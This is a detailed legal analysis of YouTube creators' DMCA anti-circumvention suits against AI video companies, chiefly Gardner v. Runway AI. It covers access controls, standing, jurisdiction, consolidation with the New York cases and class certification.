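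In *Reddit v. SerpApi*, Google had used a system called SearchGuard, which tests whether a person or a program is requesting search results and blocks many programs. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge compared it to facial-recognition technology that opens a door for residents but not for other visitors. By that analogy, a system can control access even if it lets many people in.

The judge also interpreted circumvention broadly, holding that SerpApi's alleged proxies and disguised requests could plausibly avoid or bypass a barrier without disabling it. Stein's test for circumvention is stricter. Underhill had earlier rejected a requirement that a defendant disable or void a measure, so judges within the Second Circuit disagree about what circumvention requires.

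*Reddit* supports claims about YouTube's bot detection more directly than claims about the cipher. SearchGuard distinguishes people from programs before granting access, whereas the cipher applies to everyone and any browser running YouTube's player can get past it. The *Reddit* judge also dismissed a separate claim under section 1201(b) because SearchGuard does not control what people do with content once they have it. A judge might see YouTube's restrictions on downloading as closer to a control on what people do with content than a control on access.

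### The copyright owner's authority

The statute requires a measure to operate with the copyright owner's authority, which can be a problem when a platform runs the measure but other people own the works. On 20 July 2026, eleven days before the Reddit ruling, a California judge dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi over SearchGuard. Google had not alleged facts showing that the owners of the material in its search results had authorised the system, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. The judge also ruled out claims over results that contained no copyrighted material.

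Google amended its complaint, and SerpApi (2026) asked the judge to dismiss it again, still disputing that copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard. In *Reddit*, by contrast, the judge found it enough that the owners had broadly authorised measures to control access, even if they had not approved the particular system.

Gardner should be able to meet this requirement more easily than Google. YouTube creators upload their work directly to the company that operates the barrier, and Gardner says he relied on its statements about protecting creators. He could strengthen the claim by alleging plainly that he authorised YouTube to limit how people obtain his videos.

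### The barriers in Gardner's complaint

Gardner's complaint mentions YouTube's terms of service, streaming-only access, controls against direct downloads, and detection mechanisms. Some of these fit the test much better than others.

YouTube's terms of service do not control access, for the same reason that a robots.txt file does not. The YouTubers suing OpenAI expressly say that their theory does not depend on a breach of the terms.

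Streaming-only access is also weak as a separate measure. *Yout* offers some support for it, but the term mostly describes the result of YouTube's design, and a court would want to know what technology keeps viewers from the file. If the only barrier were the lack of a download button, Runway would have a strong argument that no process controls access.

Of the barriers Gardner cites, the controls against direct downloads are the most promising, if he means the rolling cipher. Judges accepted similar claims in the Udio and Suno cases, but the record companies had named the cipher and the downloading program, and Gardner names neither. In that respect his complaint is closer to the one in *Hattler*, which, according to Ted Entertainment, did not identify any technological measures. If he described the cipher in an amended complaint, a judge in Los Angeles would probably let the claim continue.

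The detection mechanisms could also count as access controls, because the Ninth Circuit held in *MDY* that a measure can control access by cutting people off when it detects something unauthorised. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a Los Angeles judge accepted a CAPTCHA as an access control. Chambers questions whether courts will keep accepting them now that programs can solve many CAPTCHAs. *MDY* suggests this should not be decisive, since a barrier does not have to be hard to defeat.

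The evidence about Runway's methods fits this theory fairly well. Using proxies does not unlock the cipher, but under the reasoning in *Reddit* it may be a way of avoiding a block. Gardner would need to show that YouTube blocked suspicious IP addresses rather than only slowing them down, because a slowed user could still get the videos.

Runway could cite the Copyright Office, which wrote in October 2024 that switching between internet addresses did not appear to circumvent an effective control. But the Office said it had a "thin record", and it was considering exemptions from the law, not a claim about YouTube. Runway could also argue that bot detection is a general security tool for the whole site, including parts with no copyrighted material. That argument is weaker for YouTube's video servers than for Google's search results, because most of what the servers deliver is copyrighted video.

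Gardner could add allegations about the temporary addresses and proof-of-origin tokens described in other suits. A Los Angeles judge accepted both as plausible access controls in the case against Snap. But OpenAI has argued that some of YouTube's measures may not have existed when OpenAI obtained its videos, and Runway could raise the same objection. Any protection YouTube introduced after Gen-3's release could not have restricted Runway's access when it collected the videos for that model.

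## How judges have ruled on YouTubers' suits against other AI companies

Between August and October 2026, three California judges refused to dismiss YouTubers' circumvention claims against Snap, ByteDance and Apple. Ted Entertainment (whose channels include h3h3 Productions), Matt Fisher (MrShortGame Golf) and Golfholics brought all three suits. By early April they had filed seven suits with the same section 1201(a) claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). The other four are against OpenAI, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta.

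| Company | Latest known step in the creators' suit |
|---|---|
| Snap | Judge Birotte in Los Angeles refused to dismiss it on 19 August 2026 |
| ByteDance | Judge Corley in San Francisco refused to dismiss it on 2 October 2026 |
| Apple | Judge Seeborg in San Francisco refused to dismiss it on 9 October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Motion to dismiss due for a hearing in San Jose on 17 December 2026 |
| Amazon | Amazon has asked a Seattle court to dismiss it |
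| Nvidia | Nvidia asked a San Jose court to dismiss it in February 2026 |
| Meta | No known ruling by late August 2026 |

These rulings establish only that the claims could succeed if the creators prove their allegations. None of the three judges found that a company had scraped any videos, and each could still decide, after seeing evidence, that the barriers control only copying. A company usually cannot appeal at this stage, so the Ninth Circuit may not consider YouTube's barriers for years. The creators can now demand the companies' records, and the companies have more reason to settle.

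The same plaintiffs made much the same argument each time, so the rulings are also less independent than they look. But they do show that the argument can persuade different judges.

### Snap

The creators sued Snap on 23 January 2026 over AI models that make videos from text or images. They named two datasets that they alleged contained hundreds of their videos, according to *Content Creators Claim Snap Wrongfully 'Scrapes' Content From YouTube to Train AI*, a summary on ClassAction.org. The barriers at issue included the rolling cipher, temporary file addresses and proof-of-origin tokens.

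MLex's *Snap files reply in support of dismissing US DMCA case* (2026) reported that Snap's main defence was that the claim concerned bulk copying of videos anyone could already stream, not access to them. Birotte disagreed. The creators' lawyers quoted his reasoning five days after the ruling in Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Apple's Motion to Dismiss* (2026). He held that YouTube's measures control access by "ensuring access only through the permitted channel", meaning its streaming system. He also held that a user does not have to "affirmatively interact with a visible barrier", so it made no difference that viewers never notice the cipher.

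Birotte accepted that the cipher might also restrict downloading. He relied on *MDY*, the *World of Warcraft* case, for the idea that a measure can control access even after someone has initially gained it.

In its *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2026), ByteDance told the judge in its own case that Birotte was wrong to treat YouTube's whole streaming system as one barrier. The company argued that the law requires a judge to examine each measure separately. The Ninth Circuit did this in *MDY* and found that Blizzard's software controlled access to some parts of the game but not to others.

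The criticism is reasonable, and a judge who has evidence about YouTube's system will probably have to assess each measure separately. Some may fail. The cipher is the most likely to pass, because it applies to every viewer.

*Snap* is the most useful of the three rulings for Gardner because Birotte sits in the same district court as Judge Gee, who is hearing Gardner's case. She does not have to follow him, but judges usually want a good reason to disagree with a colleague who has just decided the same issue. Birotte has also combined the creators' suit with a similar one, *Chmura v. Snap*, and appointed two interim lead lawyers, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Ted Entertainment, Chmura copyright suits v. Snap now consolidated*.

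### ByteDance

The suit against ByteDance concerns models such as MagicVideo, which creates videos from text and images, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). The creators allege that the company obtained more than 100 million clips. They rewrote their complaint in April after ByteDance moved to dismiss it, and ByteDance then moved to dismiss the new version.

The amended complaint describes five barriers: the cipher, temporary file addresses, proof-of-origin tokens, limits on requests from suspicious internet addresses, and CAPTCHAs. ByteDance argued that the cipher, temporary addresses and tokens affect only how someone retrieves a file. It said the request limits and CAPTCHAs do not operate "in the ordinary course", as the statute requires, because YouTube uses them only when traffic looks unusual. Two programs could request the same video and only one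 might face a CAPTCHA.

That example does not prove much, because a bot-detection system operates normally when it stops bots and leaves most people alone. But ByteDance has a better point about what the creators must prove later, because a company that never triggered a CAPTCHA did not have to get past one.

ByteDance also compared the cipher to a lock on a cinema's projection booth, which stops the audience from taking the film reel home but does not control access to the film on the screen. The creators could reply that the lock would control whether anybody saw the film if the projectionist had to open it before every showing, which is how they say the cipher works.

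The company's strongest technical argument was that DVD encryption scrambles the film itself, so nobody can watch it without decrypting it, whereas YouTube's cipher scrambles only the address of a file. That is a real difference from *VidAngel*, the Ninth Circuit's DVD case. How much that difference matters depends on whether someone could reach the video without a valid address, which is a factual question that requires evidence.

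Judge Corley refused to dismiss the suit on 2 October. She found that the creators had plausibly alleged that ByteDance circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, Law360 reported. The claim needs only one of those protections to be an access control, so it could continue even if the others turn out not to be.

The complaint survived even though it was vague about ByteDance's methods. The creators made many of their allegations on information and belief, and they named yt-dlp, which is based on YouTube-DL, only as an example of a tool ByteDance might have used. ByteDance objected that they had not said which barrier protected which video, or how the company got past it.

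### Apple

The creators accuse Apple of using their videos to train models that turn text into video. Apple's first response stressed that the public could watch the videos freely: "No password. No payment. No lock. No key." Apple also said YouTube's terms of service allowed it to access the videos, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Filed by Three YouTube Channels* (2026). The terms restrict downloading, so this argument helps Apple only if getting a video's file is no different from watching it.

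After the creators amended their complaint, Apple asked for dismissal again on 28 July (*Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). In Apple's analogy, Section 1201(a) would cover a work in a "black box", which hides its contents, but apparently not one in a "glass box", whose contents people can see but not take. Ted Entertainment answered that YouTube is a black box by this definition, because nobody can stream a video without satisfying the cipher or supplying a token.

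Apple also argued that checks running in the background do not count, because users never see a prompt. The creators cited Birotte's ruling against that argument. To show circumvention, they alleged that Apple used tools such as yt-dlp to make "bootleg credentials" that passed for an ordinary viewer's, and changed its internet addresses to avoid blocks. These allegations are more specific than those in the ByteDance suit. They also address Runway's potential defence that downloading software merely carries out YouTube's own process, because the creators describe the credentials as false.

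Judge Seeborg let the claim go ahead on 9 October, MediaPost reported. The company can still contest how the credentials worked and whether it used the tools.

The creators had told Seeborg that eight courts had rejected Apple's arguments, but only one of those decisions, *Snap*, came in a YouTubers' suit against an AI company. The others include *Yout*, in which the alleged circumventer was the plaintiff, and four rulings in cases about AI music generators. One of those four rulings adopted the reasoning of another.

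### What harm does a download do?

ByteDance argued that the creators had no right to sue because, after someone downloads a video, its creator still has it and the public can still watch it. Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy, a requirement called standing under Article III of the Constitution. Section 1203 separately requires that a violation of section 1201 or 1202 injured the plaintiff.

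The creators described six kinds of harm, four of which depend on views. They said they had lost advertising income, a share of Premium subscription income, promotion by YouTube's recommendation system, and progress towards joining YouTube's Partner Program, through which creators earn money. They also described harm to the market for their videos and loss of control over them.

ByteDance had a good answer to the claims about views. A program that collects files for training does not watch advertisements or stop anyone else from watching the videos. ByteDance also probably would not otherwise have played 100 million clips through YouTube's player.

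The market theory is more promising, because a company that wanted the files could have paid for them. But the creators originally said only that ByteDance downloaded videos instead of buying copies, and they described the loss as a missed licence fee later, in a brief. ByteDance pointed out that the complaint mentioned no market for licences to train AI on these videos, no earlier licence and no negotiations. It argued that loss of control just restated the same harm.

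ByteDance also argued that all six harms came from copying and training rather than from circumvention. Section 1201(a) prohibits getting past a barrier and does not cover later uses of the work, as the Fifth Circuit held in *MGE v. GE* (2010). ByteDance said the creators were therefore trying to collect damages for infringement without registering their videos or facing a fair use defence. The creators benefit from *MDY*'s holding that circumvention is a separate wrong from infringement, but the same holding lets ByteDance demand a separate injury.

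The creators replied that none of the harm would have happened without the circumvention. This seems the more natural view, since a shop owner's loss from a burglary includes the stolen stock as well as the broken lock. The comparison is imperfect because the creators keep their videos, but they can still lose the chance to charge for a copy.

Judges have disagreed about similar questions under section 1202, another part of the DMCA, which deals with removing copyright information such as an author's name. A New York court dismissed a suit against OpenAI because the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024). In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria let a section 1202 claim against Meta continue in March 2025, treating the removal as interference with a property right (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California,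 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*).

ByteDance tried to distinguish *Kadrey* by noting that section 1202 expressly links the removal of copyright information to infringement, whereas section 1201(a) has no such link for circumvention. The sections do differ, but that doesn't show that circumvention harms nobody. The judge in the Reddit case, which did involve section 1201, also found sufficient injury.

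Corley found that the creators had plausibly alleged harm, Law360 reported. They needed only one adequate theory, and the best of their six seems to be that they lost a fee for the use of their videos. So far they have only alleged that loss, and to recover actual damages they would need evidence of what someone would have paid.

Corley had earlier dismissed *Tanzer v. Adobe*, another copyright suit over AI training, on 20 August, partly for lack of standing. The plaintiffs had not given enough facts to support the inference that Adobe had trained its model on their works. According to ByteDance, she required facts that made the inference "plausible rather than merely possible". ByteDance's own main objection to standing concerned what had caused the harm, not whose videos it had taken. Together, the two rulings suggest that creators at this stage must connect the company to their own work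 but need not give a precise account of their losses.

### Who has to be injured when YouTube runs the barrier?

ByteDance also argued that the creators could not sue because YouTube owns and operates the barriers. The creators had said that they "delegated technical implementation" to YouTube. ByteDance warned that, under the creators' theory, a blogger on Medium or a musician on Spotify who didn't know what protections the platform used could still sue anyone who scraped it.

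This would allow a great many people to sue, but each would need a protected work of their own that someone had obtained by circumventing a barrier. Section 1203 does not limit claims to those who operate the barriers, and barriers exist to protect the work.

Google had trouble in its own suit against SerpApi because it had not shown that the owners of the works authorised its barrier. Under ByteDance's argument, the owners could not sue either, because they did not operate the barrier. A scraper might then face no claim unless one company both owned the works and operated the barrier. Corley refused to dismiss the suit, so ByteDance's argument did not stop the creators.

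### Amazon and the missing link to datasets

Amazon has attacked a weaker part of the creators' case, the evidence that it took their videos at all. The *Class Action Complaint*, filed in Seattle, accuses Amazon of scraping millions of YouTube videos to train its video generator, Nova Reel. Amazon says the allegations are "entirely speculative" because the creators have not linked the company to certain datasets, Law360 reported.

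Datasets matter because they are often the only thing an outsider can check. But finding a creator's videos in a dataset is not evidence against Amazon unless something connects Amazon to that dataset. Suing every company that makes a video generator, on the assumption that they all must have used YouTube, would be the kind of guesswork Amazon describes.

There are two reasons to be less sympathetic to Amazon. Companies seldom publish their training data, so a strict rule would let them avoid suits by keeping quiet. Amazon also told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that it believed its use of the videos was legal, which suggests that it did use them, though it does not identify a dataset or prove that Amazon downloaded anything.

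*Tanzer* is the most relevant ruling for Amazon, because Corley dismissed that case when a similar link was missing. But it does not bind the Seattle court, and it concerned infringement. *Snap* gives the other side only limited support, because the creators in that case had named datasets containing their videos. In late August, lawyers in the ByteDance and Apple suits filed briefs that cited no decision on Amazon's motion.

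### The other suits and rulings for defendants

Judge Freeman is due to hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 17 December, according to Ted Entertainment. The motion relies partly on OpenAI's distinction between a work and a file, and on doubts about when YouTube introduced some of its protections.

Nvidia moved to dismiss the suit against it in February (NVIDIA, *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). The suit was still on the map of AI copyright cases that ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) published on 31 August. Neither the creators nor ByteDance cited a ruling from the Nvidia or Meta suits in their late August briefs, although both sides had good reason to cite one that helped them.

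On 24 August Ted Entertainment told the judge in the Apple case that every court to consider YouTube's measures since *VidAngel* had rejected Apple's arguments. Three days later ByteDance replied to similar claims and could cite only older decisions in support, *Hattler* (2017) and *Lasica v. America Online* (2015). Both came from the Los Angeles district court, which makes them potentially useful to Runway, but the Ninth Circuit decided *VidAngel* after both.

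Defendants have won related cases on grounds other than YouTube's cipher. OpenAI defeated a circumvention claim in December 2025 because Judge Stein held that a robots.txt file does not control access. Adobe won *Tanzer* because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to Adobe's model. Gardner's complaint is vulnerable to both arguments because it relies partly on YouTube's written terms and does not identify his videos.

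By May 2026, plaintiffs had filed more than twenty section 1201 suits over automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data, according to Chambers. Having so many cases gives defendants more chances to get a different ruling. A single appeals court ruling could take precedence over all the trial judges' decisions in its region.

### How Gardner's complaint compares

The creators who sued Snap identified their channels and said that hundreds of their videos were in named datasets, while Gardner identifies no channel, video or dataset entry of his own. Judge Gee could therefore fully agree with Birotte's ruling on access controls and still dismiss Gardner's suit for the reason Corley dismissed *Tanzer*.

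Gardner's complaint also gives much less detail about the barriers than the one against ByteDance, which described five measures and what each did. It contains little about harm as well. Gardner says Runway did not pay creators or ask their permission, which comes close to a claim for a lost licence fee, but he does not describe a market for such licences or say that he would have sold one. Developing that claim would help him more than copying all six theories of harm from the ByteDance suit, since the claims about lost views are weak. Any evidence that AI companies pay for comparable videos would help him now, and again later if he has to prove damages.

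Gardner does, though, have better support for his claims about Runway's own conduct than the creators had against ByteDance. He can cite the former Runway employee's account and the leaked spreadsheet, while they could offer yt-dlp only as an example of what ByteDance might have used. Amazon's objection about guesswork would therefore be much less convincing from Runway, except about Gardner's own videos.

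Like Gardner, the creators suing ByteDance made the mistake of asking the court to order the company to "cease infringing" their exclusive rights. ByteDance cited this wording as proof that their real complaint was infringement. The wording did not defeat their suit, but Gardner gains nothing by giving Runway the same argument.

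## The parallel New York suits and where Gardner's case stands

Gardner's suit is one of three that accuse Runway of getting past YouTube's barriers. The other two are in New York, where Judge Lewis Kaplan has combined them. By early November 2026, a New York judge had refused to dismiss the claims. Gardner's suit began in Los Angeles, and it is unclear whether it is still there.

### The two New York complaints

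| Suit | Creator | Court and case number | Filed | How Runway allegedly got the videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ace Cam v. Runway AI* | Random Golf Club | New York, 1:26-cv-01362 | 18 February 2026 | yt-dlp, proxies, virtual machines, changing internet addresses |
| *Gardner v. Runway AI* | David Vance Gardner | Los Angeles, 2:26-cv-01941 | 23 February 2026 | Unnamed scraping tools and downloading software |
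| *Businessing v. Runway AI* | Ali Spagnola | New York, 1:26-cv-01655 | 27 February 2026 | Automated tools, virtual machines, changing internet addresses |

The New York case numbers come from an order by Kaplan. AI Law Wiki's *Businessing LLC v Runway AI Inc* gives a different number for Ace Cam's suit and wrongly places Spagnola's in Los Angeles. Ace Cam's filing date comes from the wiki. The suit could have been filed at most a few days later, because Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *DMCA strikes yet again* (2026) reported on 24 February that Kaplan already had the case.

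The same lawyer, Mark Svensson, filed both New York suits, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Runway AI sued yet again for alleged DMCA violation* (2026). Like Gardner, both creators base their main claim on section 1201(a), but they describe Runway's methods in more detail.

*Ace Cam v. Runway AI tries to reframe the core question*, a chatbot-written post on Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, gives the fullest account of Ace Cam's complaint, but its details are less reliable than the complaint itself. According to the post, the complaint lists yt-dlp, a downloading program based on YouTube-DL, along with proxies and virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that a company can rent and replace within minutes, often getting a new internet address each time. Runway could therefore have kept downloading from a new address if YouTube blocked the old one.

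Some of this detail may not come from evidence about Runway. According to 80 Level, the former employee's account concerned YouTube-DL, not yt-dlp, and the main press reports on the leak mention proxies but not virtual machines. The chatbot also found a passage in Ace Cam's complaint that seems to describe Runway as the owner of Snapchat. Svensson may have adapted part of a complaint against Snap. If so, a judge should ask whether the technical allegations were also written about another company.

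Spagnola's complaint focuses on how YouTube detects automated programs. According to AI Law Wiki, it describes download rate limits and blocks on suspicious internet addresses, and alleges that Runway avoided them by changing addresses and using cloud computers. Bloomberg Law reported that she also accuses Runway of bypassing copy controls, an act that section 1201 does not ban.

Neither summary mentions the rolling cipher, the barrier that has most helped similar claims survive in 2026. The original New York complaints may have been no stronger than Gardner's on that point. Their larger advantage is that Spagnola identified her channel and counted her videos, while Gardner identifies none.

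### Kaplan's consolidation order

On 27 March 2026 Kaplan granted the two New York plaintiffs' request to combine their suits. Under his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Consolidate Actions* (2026), the suits proceed as one case through trial and any appeal. He reasoned that both arose from the same facts and that combining them would avoid duplicate discovery and conflicting rulings.

He appointed Tom Kherkher and Gary Klinger, neither of whom represents Gardner, as interim co-lead lawyers for the proposed class. They have exclusive responsibility for drafting complaints, choosing class representatives, conducting discovery and negotiating any settlement. Other lawyers may act for the plaintiffs only with their permission.

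Kaplan also gave the plaintiffs 45 days, until 11 May, to replace the two original complaints with one. By then, Judge Hellerstein of the same court had let Sony's claim about the rolling cipher go ahead against Udio. Kherkher and Klinger therefore had good reason to include the cipher if Svensson had left it out.

Under the clause that matters most to Gardner, a related suit later filed in or transferred to Kaplan's district joins the combined case automatically unless a party objects within ten calendar days.

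The clause does not bring Gardner's case to New York. The order lists only the two New York suits, and Kaplan cannot take a case from a court in Los Angeles. Gardner's case would first have to be transferred, and the ten days would begin only after that. An objection would not guarantee him a separate case, since Kaplan could overrule it.

### The New York ruling against Runway

By early November, a New York federal judge had refused to dismiss a proposed class action accusing Runway of scraping YouTube users' videos, Law360 reported. This was almost certainly Kaplan's ruling in the combined case. The judge found the federal copyright claims sufficiently alleged at this stage. Law360's summary does not give Runway's arguments or the judge's reasons, so it is not yet clear whether the ruling decided that the rolling cipher controls access.

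Runway probably argued, as Apple and Snap did, that YouTube's barriers restrict only copying. If so, the judge either rejected the argument or left it until there is evidence, as Hellerstein did in the Udio case. A full explanation of why the barriers control access would help Gardner in any court, but a decision to wait for evidence would give him little to cite.

Under the federal rules, Runway had 14 days after the ruling to answer the complaint, unless the judge set another deadline. The plaintiffs can then seek Runway's records. Runway can ask the judge for permission to appeal, and it may get another chance to contest the claim when the Second Circuit decides *Yout v. RIAA*.

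### Can a Los Angeles court hear the case?

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the defendant. Runway is based in New York and incorporated in Delaware. New York courts clearly have jurisdiction, because a company can be sued on any claim in the state where it has its main office. A California court has jurisdiction only if Gardner's claim arises from or relates to something Runway did in California or aimed at the state.

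In the complaint, Wolfson and Greenbaum allege that Runway does significant business in the Los Angeles district and that a substantial part of the conduct happened there. They give no facts to support the second allegation, such as where Runway's staff or computers were when they downloaded the videos. Selling subscriptions to Californians connects Runway to the state, but Gardner is suing over how Runway collected training videos.

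Gardner's best precedent is probably *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit let a Californian sue a Canadian e-commerce company in California over data it had allegedly taken from his phone. The court held that a company can aim its conduct at California even if it does the same thing everywhere else. But Shopify allegedly took the data from a device it knew was in California, while Runway allegedly took files from Google's servers, perhaps without knowing where the creators lived.

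Google's headquarters are in California, which helps somewhat, but they are in the north of the state. The Ninth Circuit treats each federal district as a separate state under the special rule on where to bring copyright cases. If that rule covers section 1201 claims, Gardner needs a sufficient connection with the Los Angeles district itself. He lives there, but a plaintiff's home alone is not enough.

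Runway could also question whether a California court has power over claims by creators in other states, an issue that would not arise in New York. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Supreme Court barred people from outside California from joining a suit there over a drug they had neither bought nor taken in the state. That case was not a class action, and several appeals courts have declined to extend its rule to unnamed class members.

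Runway is already defending *Andersen* in California, and EVOX sued it there too, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Runway can still contest the California court's personal jurisdiction over it in Gardner's case, but it loses that right if it leaves the objection out of its first motion or answer.

Even a successful objection might not end the case, because a judge who lacks power over a defendant can transfer the suit to a court that has it, most likely one in New York in this case.

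### Which court should go first?

If both courts can hear the dispute, judges usually begin with the first-filed rule, which lets a federal court pause, transfer or dismiss a case if a similar one was filed earlier in another federal court. In *Kohn Law Group v. Auto Parts Manufacturing Mississippi* (2015), the Ninth Circuit required only that the parties and issues be substantially similar.

The rule favours New York. Ace Cam apparently sued five days before Gardner, over the same conduct and under the same section. In class actions, judges often compare the proposed classes instead of the named plaintiffs, and the two classes here are defined in very similar ways. According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, Ace Cam's proposed class is built around YouTube videos that Runway obtained "at file level" by circumvention.

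Gardner could reply that a five-day gap should matter little. The rule is discretionary, and judges sometimes set it aside when suits were filed at nearly the same time. That argument is weaker now than it was in February, because the New York case has since gained lead lawyers and survived a motion to dismiss. Judge Gee would have little reason to repeat that work in Los Angeles.

Runway could also request a transfer under section 1404(a) of the federal judicial code, which lets a judge move a case for the convenience of the parties and witnesses and in the interest of justice. Runway's office is in New York, and probably so are many of its records and witnesses. Gardner lives in Los Angeles. Courts normally respect a plaintiff's choice of court, but the Ninth Circuit gives that choice less weight in a class action. Spagnola's company is also based in California, according to AI Law Wiki,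 but it sued in New York.

West Coast judges do transfer cases to New York, as Magistrate Judge You (2022) did from Oregon in *Mason v. Themarysue, LLC et al* at the defendants' request. Eleven Labs (2024), an AI voice company, also asked a Delaware court to send a suit by audiobook narrators and others to New York, but the case was still with a Delaware judge when it settled, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map of AI copyright cases.

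Gardner's lawyers could ask for the transfer themselves. In a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, plaintiffs who had sued in Indiana sought a transfer to join an earlier suit in New York. Wolfson and Greenbaum might prefer a transfer to losing a dispute over jurisdiction, especially if Kherkher and Klinger offered them a share of the work.

The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges, can also bring similar cases from different districts before one judge for everything up to trial. OpenAI asked the panel to centralise twelve copyright suits from California and New York in northern California, but the panel sent them to New York. It is less likely to step in for three suits against Runway, because two already share a judge and an ordinary transfer would be simpler.

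### What a move to New York would change

If the case were transferred, Gardner would lose the Ninth Circuit precedents that help him most. A federal court that receives a transferred case applies its own circuit's reading of federal law, as the Second Circuit held in *Menowitz v. Brown* (1993). *MDY v. Blizzard* would therefore no longer bind the judge, so Gardner might have to connect circumvention to copyright infringement, and Runway would have more room to argue fair use.

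He would lose less on access. *Disney v. VidAngel*, the Ninth Circuit's DVD case, would no longer be binding, but the Second Circuit held similarly in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that permission to watch a DVD does not include permission to decrypt it. Gardner could use that distinction against the argument that anyone free to watch a YouTube video is also free to get at its file.

Kaplan tried that case himself in 2000, when it was called *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, and ruled for the film studios. He rejected the fair use defence and the argument that the discs' encryption was too weak to control access effectively. The case concerned distributing a decryption program rather than using one, so it does not settle Gardner's claim, but his ruling gives Runway little reason to expect him to be sceptical of section 1201.

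*Yout* is the greater uncertainty. A broad ruling there that YouTube's barriers are not access controls could end the New York claims, but a Los Angeles judge could decline to follow it.

A New York trial-court ruling in the Reddit case is also helpful to Gardner on the copyright owner's authority. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge found that Reddit's user agreement and its contract with Google together plausibly authorised Google's barrier. Gardner could make a shorter version of that argument, though Kaplan would not have to follow the ruling.

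The state-law claims would probably do worse. Under *Van Dusen v. Barrack* (1964), California law would normally still govern Gardner's unfair competition claim after a transfer for convenience. But preemption is a federal question, so the New York court would apply Second Circuit precedent. The Second Circuit held in *Briarpatch v. Phoenix Pictures* (2004) that copyright law preempted an unjust enrichment claim. The lead lawyers might also leave both claims out of the combined complaint, since the original New York suits appear to have rested on section 1201.

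Gardner would notice the loss of control most, because Wolfson and Greenbaum could no longer set the strategy and Kherkher and Klinger would not have to choose him as a class representative. But being an ordinary class member might help him. At this stage, he could rely on Spagnola's account of her videos and would not have to show in his own complaint that Runway took one of his. He would still need some evidence that it did to share in any recovery.

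Runway could benefit from either a transfer to New York or staying in Los Angeles. A transfer would spare it from defending the same conduct in two courts and would remove *MDY* from the case. But Gardner's complaint is the weakest of the three, and Runway might get it dismissed in Los Angeles. A dismissal there would help Runway little beyond Gardner's own case, since it would not bind the New York plaintiffs.

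### Gardner's case

Gardner's case was before Judge Gee in spring 2026. Law360's docket page, *David Vance Gardner v. Runway AI, Inc*, lists her as the judge and shows no transfer, although its only news coverage is from February.

Later accounts conflict on whether Gardner's case has been consolidated with the other two. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, in its report on Kaplan's order, expected the case to "be folded within this consolidation". AI Law Wiki describes all three cases as already consolidated, but Kaplan's order does not include Gardner's, and the wiki has other errors about these suits. It may have mistaken an expected step for a completed one.

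The last known record of the case is from 29 August 2026, when the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World still showed Gardner's suit on its map separately from the two under Kaplan's name, with no judge listed. This suggests that the case was still open and had not joined the New York suits, though the blog may not have updated the entry.

One detail on the map, however, suggests that Gardner's case may have been transferred. The map's link for the case leads to CourtListener, a free archive of court records that numbers its pages in the order it creates them. The number for Gardner's suit is much higher than those for the New York suits, and also higher than those for the YouTubers' suits against Amazon, OpenAI and Apple, which they had all filed by early April. A transfer could explain this, because the receiving court opens a new docket, but CourtListener may have added the Los Angeles case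 late.

Neither court is known to have ruled on Gardner's claims as of early December 2026. If his case is still in Los Angeles, Runway can cite the progress of the New York case as a reason to pause or move his. If his case has moved to New York, it became part of the combined case after ten days unless someone objected, and the court's refusal to dismiss that case may already cover his claim.

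## Whether a class could be certified and what it could win

Most of the value of Gardner's claim depends on whether a judge certifies a class. Section 1203 caps statutory damages at $2,500 per act of circumvention, so a creator with only a few videos could not justify the cost of suing alone. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the test for certification in both Los Angeles and New York.

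Copyright owners have seldom passed that test. The law firm White & Case counted about ten US intellectual property cases since 2003 in which plaintiffs sought certification, almost always without success (*The Sleeping Bear of AI Litigation Is Starting to Wake Up*, 2025). In 2013 a New York judge called a proposed class of copyright owners suing YouTube a "Frankenstein monster", meaning that the plaintiffs had tried to join parts that did not match (Stern, *Taming the "Frankenstein Monster"*, 2015).

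The main exception in AI is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which Judge Alsup certified a class of authors and publishers whose books Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Class Certification*, 2025). The plaintiffs could prove the downloading for the whole class at once, largely from Anthropic's own records, and creators suing Runway would need to do the same.

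### Numbers, common questions and representation

Rule 23(a) first requires a class too large for its members to sue one by one. The leaked Runway spreadsheet lists thousands of channels, so this should be easy to show.

The members must also share a question whose answer settles an important issue for all of them. One such question is whether YouTube's rolling cipher controls access to videos. If it controls only copying, every member's claim based on the cipher fails. Another is whether Runway's downloading software circumvented the cipher. These questions might not have a single answer if YouTube changed its barriers while Runway was collecting videos, or if Runway's staff used several tools. A judge could then divide the class by date or method.

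Gardner's claim must be typical of the class's claims, so he has to show that Runway took at least one of his videos. He must also own the claim he brings. Alsup removed two writers as class representatives because they had transferred their copyrights to their own companies, but he let the companies stay. Many YouTubers also work through companies, as both New York plaintiffs do. If a company owns Gardner's videos, his lawyers should add it as a plaintiff.

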